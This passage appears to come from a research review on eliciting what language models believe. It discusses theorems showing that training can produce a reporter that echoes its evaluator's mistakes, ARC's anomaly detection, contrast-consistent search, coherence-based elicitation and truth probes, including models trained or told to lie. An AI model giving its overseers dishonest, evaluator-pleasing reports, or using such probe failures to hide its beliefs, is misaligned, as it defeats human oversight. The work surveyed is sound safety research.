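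|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

They prove one theorem for evaluators who make mistakes in training and another for evaluators who do not.

**Mistakes during training.** An evaluator's mistakes are *learnable* if, for some observations *o* that the agent can make in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

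arg maxᵧ Pr(E = y | *o*) ≠ arg maxᵧ Pr(Y = y | *o*),

where "arg max" means the value of y with the highest probability. Suppose 50 pieces of training code contain a loop that runs once too often, and the engineer passes 45 of them. When the agent sees such a loop, it earns 45 points out of 50 by answering "correct" and only 5 by answering "incorrect". An agent is *robustly capable* if it always follows the policy with the highest expected reward, so every robustly capable agent will answer "correct". It also knows better, by the earlier theorem that a capable enough agent has a nearly accurate picture of its environment. It is therefore dishonest about these loops.

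Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer passes one faulty piece of code in ten, and nothing in the code indicates which, "incorrect" is still the most likely verdict for any faulty piece, so honest reports still score best.

**No mistakes during training.** Suppose now that the engineer is always right in training but would be wrong in some other circumstances. The proof has four steps:

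1. In training, rewarding true answers and rewarding agreement with the engineer favour exactly the same policies.
2. In the other circumstances, they favour different policies.
3. An agent that aims at agreement everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, but dishonest elsewhere.
4. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce this one.

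### How much the theorems rule out

With a perfect evaluator, the theorem implies only that training *may* produce the simulator. It may also produce the honest agent, and the theorem gives no probability for either. The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of the capable agents. If so, it follows almost immediately that training could produce a bad one.

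The theorem establishes that the rewards cannot guarantee an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues make a broader claim in their abstract, that no strategy using feedback on behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem does not support this, because it covers only indifferent strategies. If two agents earn the same reward but the training algorithm reliably finds one of them first, the strategy is not indifferent. Anyone who expects honesty from this kind of training still needs a reason beyond the rewards.

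The result for learnable mistakes is stronger because it covers *every* robustly capable agent. But it requires the agent to get the best possible reward in all the training circumstances. A real network might never learn the engineer's blind spot, especially if the blind spot affects few examples, and could stay honest while getting slightly less than the best possible reward.

Both theorems, like the definition of honesty, assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables. This assumption makes a negative result stronger, since the problem arises even when both sides understand a question in the same way.

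### Would training prefer the honest reporter anyway?

One reason to expect honesty is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use this tendency in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to explain why networks sometimes do better than the people or systems that label their training data. If truthful answers match most of the labels, a network may learn to answer truthfully and never learn the exceptions.

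Favoring simple reporters helps more against careless teachers than against teachers who are fooled in the same way each time. Suppose the teacher is wrong in 100 of 10,000 runs. If the mistakes follow no pattern, a reporter that reproduces them has to store which runs they are, which takes about 800 bits. If they all come from photos taped over the lens, a short rule about how the picture looks may cover them all. Harris and colleagues make the same distinction, and give flattery as an example of a simple habit that satisfies many raters at once.

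Training might also favour whichever reporter is easier to build from what the network already contains. In small artificial worlds, ARC sees little reason for the simulator to be easier to learn, and expects ordinary training to produce the translator. The outlook is less encouraging for a network trained on human writing, which already contains much of a human simulator because it was trained to predict what people would say.

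Harris and colleagues try to use this knowledge of people. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, and after training they describe a better evaluator than any described in training. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. It scored 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and *s* points for agreeing with one, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing scored higher about half the time. The description stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed.

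When the researchers then described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without descriptions and 47.6% with randomly shuffled ones. The model learned to follow the description in only six of the nine training runs. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. Describing an unbiased evaluator raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the rate had been 82.0% before this training.

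For the vault, we could describe some labels as coming from a person who saw only the video and others as coming from the person who planned the theft, then ask the reporter for the answers of someone who knows everything. The reporter might answer from the predictor's knowledge, or it might give the answers of a very well-informed human. We couldn't use the labels to check which, because none of them come from someone who knows everything. The sums were an easier test because the researchers could check every answer.

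A more direct way around the theorems is to base the feedback on the network's internal states, as Friedl and colleagues suggest. Their proofs would then no longer apply as they stand. But the person or system that inspects the states becomes part of the evaluator, and if its mistakes are predictable, training will still reward a reporter for matching them.

### From training reporters to explaining predictions

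The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon moved away from looking for a better reward. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes asking *why* the predictor expects to see a diamond. We start with runs without tampering and look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why the predicted image stays the same. The explanation might be that the light comes from a stable arrangement of atoms. We then check whether the same explanation holds in a new run. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the image still stays the same, but because he copied the diamond's appearance.

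This approach is attractive because it does not need a dictionary. We only have to notice that the prediction came about in an unusual way, without finding the state that represents the diamond. But we learn less, because an unusual cause may be harmless. We also need a set of runs that we are sure are free of tampering, and a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have.

Researchers have tried simpler versions on language models. EleutherAI reports in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that its new methods, which estimate how parts of a network affect its output, did not consistently beat methods that use only the activations. Johnston and colleagues (2025) then compared many detectors on models deliberately given quirks, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models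 and tasks.

By 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was concentrating on the missing theory of explanation. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, its goal was to predict a network's behaviour by reasoning about it, at least as accurately as by running it on samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by an ARC researcher, has an example that shows how the two methods differ. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If we check 100 numbers and their values add up to 10, sampling gives an estimate of 10/100 = 0.1, assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's kind of estimate starts with a reason to expect an average of zero and adjusts it only for the numbers checked, which gives 10/2³⁰,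 or about 0.00000001.

Sampling assumes that the runs we check are representative of the rest. This assumption fails for an evaluation simulator, which is honest in every run we can check and dishonest in others. If we could work out from a reporter's weights how often it would mislead us, we could train it to do so less often without first having to observe an example.

ARC is still far from doing this for a reporter. Its best result concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. From the weights alone, its method estimates the average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling, but this holds on average for networks with random weights. Training puts structure into the weights, and the method would need information about that structure. According to the 2026 account, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and the search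 for unusual causes is mostly "on the back burner". The author cannot say how that search would work.

Critics have doubted that the right explanations can be found. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 critique by David Matolcsi, pointed out that an explanation of limited size would have to include any hidden plan to deceive, even though the plan makes no difference to the network's performance in training, and leave out the countless other facts that also make no difference. In a later reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC claimed that the answers were much clearer in 2026, but allowed that they might not be more comforting.

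In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the original problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. He returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He thinks every behaviour of a network very likely has a good explanation, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

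## Do the laws of logic pick out what a model believes?

A reporter can learn to simulate its teacher only if a teacher supplies answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without a teacher in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that a network's view of what is true should obey the laws of logic, so that if a statement counts as true, its negation counts as false. We might then find the network's beliefs by searching its activations for something that behaves this way. They called their version of this search *contrast-consistent search*.

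### How contrast-consistent search works

The method turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run a language model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. They then train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number is meant to be the probability that the text is true, but the researchers train the probe without labels showing which texts are true.

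The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could tell them apart by that alone. To prevent this, the researchers normalise the activations. They subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the same for the "No" texts, so both groups average zero.

Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

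- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve this, so there is also a confidence penalty, which is small only when at least one output is close to 0. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The total is 0.25 if both outputs are 0.5, and 1 if both are 0.

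To get an answer from the probe, we average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and read anything above 0.5 as "yes". But the penalties do not determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that gets every text backwards can satisfy them too. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also explain how to choose without labels. If the probe gives opposite answers for two statements, one is true and the other is false under either reading, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The probe's score for either combined statement then shows which end means "true".

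Burns and colleagues tried the method on ten collections of questions, on topics such as film reviews and common sense. On average over five language models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, they put absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to represent correct answers that it didn't give, although they add that putting correct answers before the questions had a similar effect.

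### Why every labelling passes

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a language model besides truth would keep both penalties low. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no labelling of the questions can reduce both to zero.

Let h be a labelling that gives each question a 1 for "yes" or a 0 for "no". We can choose it by tossing a coin for each question. Now take a probe whose output is p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. Its penalties are:

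- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Both penalties are squares, so they cannot be negative, and no probe can score better than zero. The probe's answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings, and all of them reach a score of zero. One is entirely right, one is entirely wrong, and the other 1,022 are mixed.

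Real probes rarely reach a perfect score, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem. For any probe and any labelling, there is another probe that has the same total penalty as the first and gives exactly the answers in the labelling. To construct it, we take each question on which the first probe disagrees with the labelling and subtract both outputs from 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency penalty at 0.01. (The original confidence penalty would change, because it looks for outputs near 0 but not for outputs near 1. The theorem uses a corrected version that treats the two alike.)

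Like the theorems about reinterpretation in logic, these results prove that the unwanted probes exist, but not that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on what stands out in the activations.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features the probes would pick up by adding distracting words to film reviews. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and the IMDb dataset, where the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained 50 probes from different random starting weights. The probes usually classified the reviews correctly when the prompts had no extra words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed"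 prompts with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic experiment on the same model and reviews, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word given as Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the text, rather than tracking an opinion.

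That explanation does not work for a third experiment, in which Alice never gave her opinion of the text. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic when a text is about a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would give, though these same probes did well on other topics. They behaved like a second-hand simulator, which reports a belief the network attributes to someone else.

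The distractions did not always work. On a smaller model with extra training to follow instructions, Alice's stated opinion worked only when the researchers repeated it several times.

The experiments also cast doubt on how much the logical penalties contribute when the method succeeds. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, uses no logic. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the activations in each contrast pair, it was right 70.1% of the time, against 71.2% for the full method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two techniques agree more often than their accuracies would predict, and that "Banana" and "Shed" disrupted both. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 post by Fabien Roger, adds that even probes with random weights can be fairly accurate. The accuracy seems to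 come mostly from the contrast pairs. The two texts in each pair are almost identical except that one is true, so once normalisation has reduced the effect of the last word, truth is often the largest difference left.

### What richer logic can rule out

Contrast-consistent search uses only negation. We could also require "and" and "or" to behave correctly. Consider three statements about the vault, none of which follows from the others or contradicts them:

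- A: the diamond is in the vault.
- B: nothing is covering the camera.
- C: there is a thief in the building.

Suppose we also ask about "not A", "A and B" and "B or C". There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label six statements true or false, but only eight are coherent, because the labels of A, B and C determine the rest.

| A | B | C | not A | A and B | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | true | true |
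| true | true | false | false | true | true |
| true | false | true | false | false | true |
| true | false | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | false | false |

*n* independent statements have 2ⁿ coherent labellings, however many compound statements we add. Compound statements are still useful because they make an arbitrary labelling unlikely to be coherent. With 20 of them added to A, B and C, a random labelling would have about one chance in a million of being coherent. A probe that sorted statements by "Banana" and "Shed" would almost certainly fail.

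In the tampered camera case, while the thief is still in the building, the seventh row describes the facts, but the teacher believes the second. The rows differ on A, B and C, yet both are coherent. So coherence rules out contradictory beliefs, but coherent beliefs can still be false.

Inconsistency is a real problem in language models. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of LLaMa-2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. We can tell that one of these answers is wrong without knowing any biology. But a model that consistently denied that albatrosses are organisms would pass this test of consistency despite being wrong.

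Logic can narrow the options much further when the statements are closely related. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) extends contrast-consistent search to sets of worked solutions to the same problem. Solutions that reach the same answer should get the same label, and solutions that reach different answers are constrained too. Suppose ten solutions reach three different answers, exactly one of which is right. The number of possible labellings falls from 1,024 to three, but two of those three still mark a wrong answer as right.

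*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that internal consistency is a good measure of a model's quality. This is plausible when the model's mistakes are scattered, because they then tend to contradict its correct answers to related questions. It is less plausible when the mistakes all come from one false picture of the world.

Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to last, because a powerful language model can simulate people, and a simulated person's beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own. Burns hoped that a model would represent few coherent points of view, so that a little extra information would be enough to choose between them. Ten questions could in principle pick out one of 1,000 points of view, if each question halved the number remaining. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there may be a great many points of view, since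 representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. And, as with the direct translator and the human simulator, we cannot use questions whose answers we know to distinguish the model's view from that of a person who gets them all right.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement to logic. They look for labels that are *mutually predictable*, meaning that a language model finds each label likely when it sees all the other examples with their labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives a set of labels the score

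U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. A labelling that follows a concept the model has already learned should score well, because the model can recognise the concept from the other examples. The contradictions matter because giving every example the same label would also be very predictable.

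Trying every labelling would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. After each change, it repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them as true or false, but exactly one claim in each opposing pair should be true, which leaves four. Mutual predictability favours the two labellings that group honesty with correct code and lying with cheating.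 The model chooses between those two using what it has learned about the word "harmless".

The method worked well on three standard tasks with Llama 3.1 models. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on the method's labels, models trained on external labels, and contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Internal coherence maximisation | Labels from outside | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
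| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human judgements) | 53.0% |

It also worked on a task that people find difficult, telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The method reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on the correct labels. This is good evidence that a search without labels can find more than a copy of ordinary human judgement.

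Wen and colleagues then designed a task to make the method fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told this rule. The method did no better than guessing. Preferring poems about the sun is coherent, but it has little to do with what the model has learned about good poetry. Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can elicit only concepts already *salient*, or prominent, in the model.

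Wen and colleagues also tested their method without the logical part of the score. Results on the misconceptions task became only moderately worse, but on the task of comparing replies, the search nearly always gave every example the same label. Logic was therefore needed to exclude this trivial solution, though they credit most of their success to mutual predictability. They add that people would still have to check whether a model trained this way interprets its instructions as intended.

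### Harder tests in 2026

The standard tasks may have been unusually favourable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that truth is often the most prominent feature of the data, that true and false examples are equally common, and that the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages.

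Canavan and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and several ways of prompting. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and repeatedly asks a model to label examples given its own earlier labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat the two methods as related, since both approximately maximise a kind of coherence. Canavan and colleagues also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which means training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Their easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger.

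In one dataset, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and changing the tense by no more than 2. The professor's opinion was apparently much more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

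Another dataset contained political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The same was true of nearly every method even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, so asking about a concept was not enough to make the methods find it.

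Normalisation creates a problem for contrast-consistent search when most answers are the same. It gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average activations, so a probe that computes a weighted sum of activations gets the same average sum for both groups. The probe therefore cannot favour "yes" on every question, even if "yes" is always right. As expected, probes trained only on correct maths solutions were much worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than probes trained on a balanced mixture. But probes trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as those trained on the mixture, which surprised the researchers.

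The methods did worse on a task closer to the intended use, in which they had to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

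**Questions without a factual answer.** The third challenge mixed maths solutions with statements about what politics *should* be like. A good method would be confident about the maths and score the political statements near the middle of the scale. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from variation among the maths solutions. If both kinds of statement had the same average score, this share would be 50% when their spreads were equal and 90% when the political scores had a third of the spread of the maths scores. The share was below 60% for every method without access to the right labels, including some that did well on the maths.

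Contrast-consistent search might fail here partly because its confidence penalty treats an output of 0.5 as a fault even when the model has no view. But the methods failed in different ways. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports in its summary that some learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapping ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

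Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which worked reliably. First, they combined as many as 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them tracked the truth. Second, they used easy questions with known answers to guide the search on hard, unlabelled ones, either by training on both at once or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. On the political statements, combining probes based on principal components was the only approach that matched factual correctness better than political leaning, but it did not help on a similar task with comments from news sites. On the malicious commands, the methods that added unlabelled data to easy questions scored no higher than 0.75, which was worse than easy questions alone had done with the larger model.

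These tests covered only a sample of methods, none of which retrain the whole model. They also did not settle whether more sophisticated consistency requirements would work better.

### Which concepts stand out

The successes show that whether a maths solution is correct, and whether a claim is a common misconception, are among the most prominent distinctions that language models draw in ordinary collections of examples. The networks therefore contain these concepts, and we can sometimes find them without labels. But how prominent a concept is depends on what else is in the text. A remark about a professor can displace mathematical correctness, and political leaning can be more prominent than factual accuracy even when the question is about facts.

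A feature can also be prominent in a network without reflecting what the network believes. A network might represent political leaning clearly because it helps to predict what people will write, without treating one side's statements as true. In the vault example, the picture could easily be more prominent than the diamond's location, so a search without labels might find the picture dictionary even without a teacher's mistakes. With no labels to reveal the error, the reporter could seem to work until somebody opened the vault.

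## Do probes trained on known facts find beliefs?

A search without labels can pick up a professor's opinion instead of the truth. Researchers can try to prevent this by training a probe on labeled statements that they know to be true or false, which excludes any feature that doesn't match the labels. They can then apply this *supervised truth probe* to statements that nobody has checked, hoping to learn what the network believes about them.

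### What the labels can teach a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical procedure:

1. Collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Run the network on each statement and record the activations at the final full stop, at one chosen layer. (A layer is one stage in the network's chain of calculations.) These language models pass information only forwards through a text, so only the activations at the end can reflect the whole statement.
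3. Subtract the average activations over all the statements, which leaves a list of numbers h for each one.
4. Adjust a list of weights w until p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)) is as close as possible to the labels. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h.
5. Test the probe on statements that it was not trained on.

Suppose there were only two activations, with h = (2, −1) and w = (1, 0.5). Then w·h = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true. If we treat the activations as the coordinates of a point, w gives a direction, and w·h grows as the point moves in that direction. Researchers therefore call w a *truth direction*.

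The labels record what the researchers take to be true. The statement that Paris is in France is true, almost everyone says it, and any network trained on internet text presumably represents it as true, so a probe could match the label by detecting any of these three properties. Other statements mostly have the same problem, because researchers can only label what they are sure of, and everybody else is usually sure of it too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list many properties that could pass for truth on such data, including "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". If some labels are wrong, a probe may even match them better by following common opinion than by following the truth. One set of supposed scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely repeated but not clearly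 true.

The vault has the same problem, because the facts, the predictor's view and the teacher's opinion all agree on simple runs.

A probe can rely on a network's beliefs without reporting them. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The best forecasts reverse the uncle's tips, so they depend entirely on his opinions but always contradict them. Likewise, a probe scored against the facts can correct a network's predictable mistakes.

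### What happens when we add "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. To check that each probe had learned something more general than the subject matter, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did well.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, a language model with about 33 billion weights. Their probes were right about 81–83% of the time on scientific facts. But when they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the unnegated versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies. These probes were right only 53–60% of the time.

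Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark next looked for simple truth directions that would carry over between topics and kinds of sentence. They found some, but the best direction for positive statements about cities differed from the best one for negated statements. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions. Activations move along a *general* direction according to whether the statement is true, with or without the word "not". Truth also moves them along a *polarity* direction, but "not" reverses that movement.

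| Statement | General | Polarity | General + 2 × polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| True, with "not" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Training a probe only on statements without "not" doesn't favor either direction. If the probe happens to give polarity twice the weight, as in the last column, it classifies every statement without "not" correctly and every negated statement wrongly.

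Many of these studies report the same kind of ranking score as Canavan and colleagues, here measuring how often a probe rates a true statement above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair the wrong way round scores 0. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested a small language model and found that a direction fitted to statements without negation scored 0.981 on other such statements but 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

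Whether the reversal happens depends on the layer. In a Llama 3.1 model with 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, they scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, where the two directions account for about equal shares of the variation related to truth. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%, but by the middle layers the general direction dominates. The two-dimensional account may therefore describe a stage in the calculation rather than the network's final representation of truth. One possible explanation is that the early layers register whether a city and a country belong together, and later layers take account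 of the "not".

### How far a truth direction carries over

Negation is one of the easier tests. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the answer that the probe trained on shorter lists failed to use. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The networks were small by current standards, with two to nine billion weights, and larger ones might track intermediate results better.

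The wording of the prompt matters too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. A probe trained without the question can therefore fail when the question is added, even though the network has the same facts available. But adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on simple facts.

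Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied the effect of adding a relevant passage before a statement. For each statement, they took the difference between the network's activations when it was about to give a true answer and when it was about to give a false one. They measured the angle between this difference with and without the passage. The two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but never fully aligned. Passages that contradicted what the network had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

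A passage can give a network reason to change a belief, so we should not expect a probe's output to stay the same. But if the passage changes the truth direction, the network encodes its beliefs differently, and a probe fitted without the passage may misread a belief that has not changed.

A probe might do well because the wording of a statement gives away whether it is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training classifiers, without a language model, on fragments of the statements Marks and Tegmark had used. On two sets of statements about which number is larger or smaller, the classifiers were right 97–99% of the time. We therefore learn almost nothing about the network from a probe that does equally well on these sets.

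Transfer to a new topic is much harder to explain by wording. When Garg trained a text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes closed 48 of the 51 percentage points between the classifier and perfect accuracy, or 94%. This is strong evidence that the probes detect something the network has computed about the statements, but it doesn't show whether that is the network's own view of a translation or an estimate of what people would say, since people who know both languages would agree on the correct translation.

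### Information that a network contains but does not use

A probe can extract accurate information that has no influence on what the network does, just as the forecaster in the share-price example could make good predictions that his uncle never acted on. Researchers test for influence by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the truth direction, and separately by how much small changes in them affected the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

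They then removed features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 12.1% of answers, and removing larger sets of these shared features changed up to 27%. Removing the 16 features that best matched the truth direction changed 6.1%, and removing 16 random features changed 0.8%. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1%. The direction therefore affects the answers, but the features that contribute most to the probe's reading are mostly not the ones that affect the answers most.

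It is less clear that the shared features act as a belief. In one test, a network told to lie answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before any features were removed. Removing the shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False" and only 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True". If the network had been lying by reversing its belief, removing signs of truth should have made it answer "True" more often. The features may instead push the network towards the word "True". But a network that answers "True" to nearly every statement is not following the instruction to lie very well, so this test is weak evidence either way.

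### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can test whether a probe follows the facts or something else by building networks in which the two differ. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 41 = 74 instead of 64.

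Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts containing "Alice", where the network gives the correct answer. A probe could therefore learn to read either the correct answer or the answer the network will give. The researchers then applied the probes to prompts containing "Bob". In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer while the network gave Bob's. In layers nearer the output, the probes sometimes switched to Bob's answer.

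The hardest test applied probes trained on Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. The best method had a ranking score of 0.79. On the same questions, probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method therefore made up about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. When the training and test questions didn't differ in difficulty, it made up 89% of the corresponding difference.

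This is good evidence that a network can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a simple probe can find it. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the network had learned the right answers, so its beliefs presumably matched the facts. The probes might also have detected what Alice would say, since she is always right. Some of the prompts were questions about whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital of a region. Bob's usual mistake is the correct reply to those prompts, and a probe that reports the real capital does not give the answer to them.

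Mallen and colleagues also found that a simple detector could distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, without being trained on any of Bob's. But in a 2025 comparison by Johnston and colleagues, no detector worked on all of their quirky models and tasks.

### Models taught false facts

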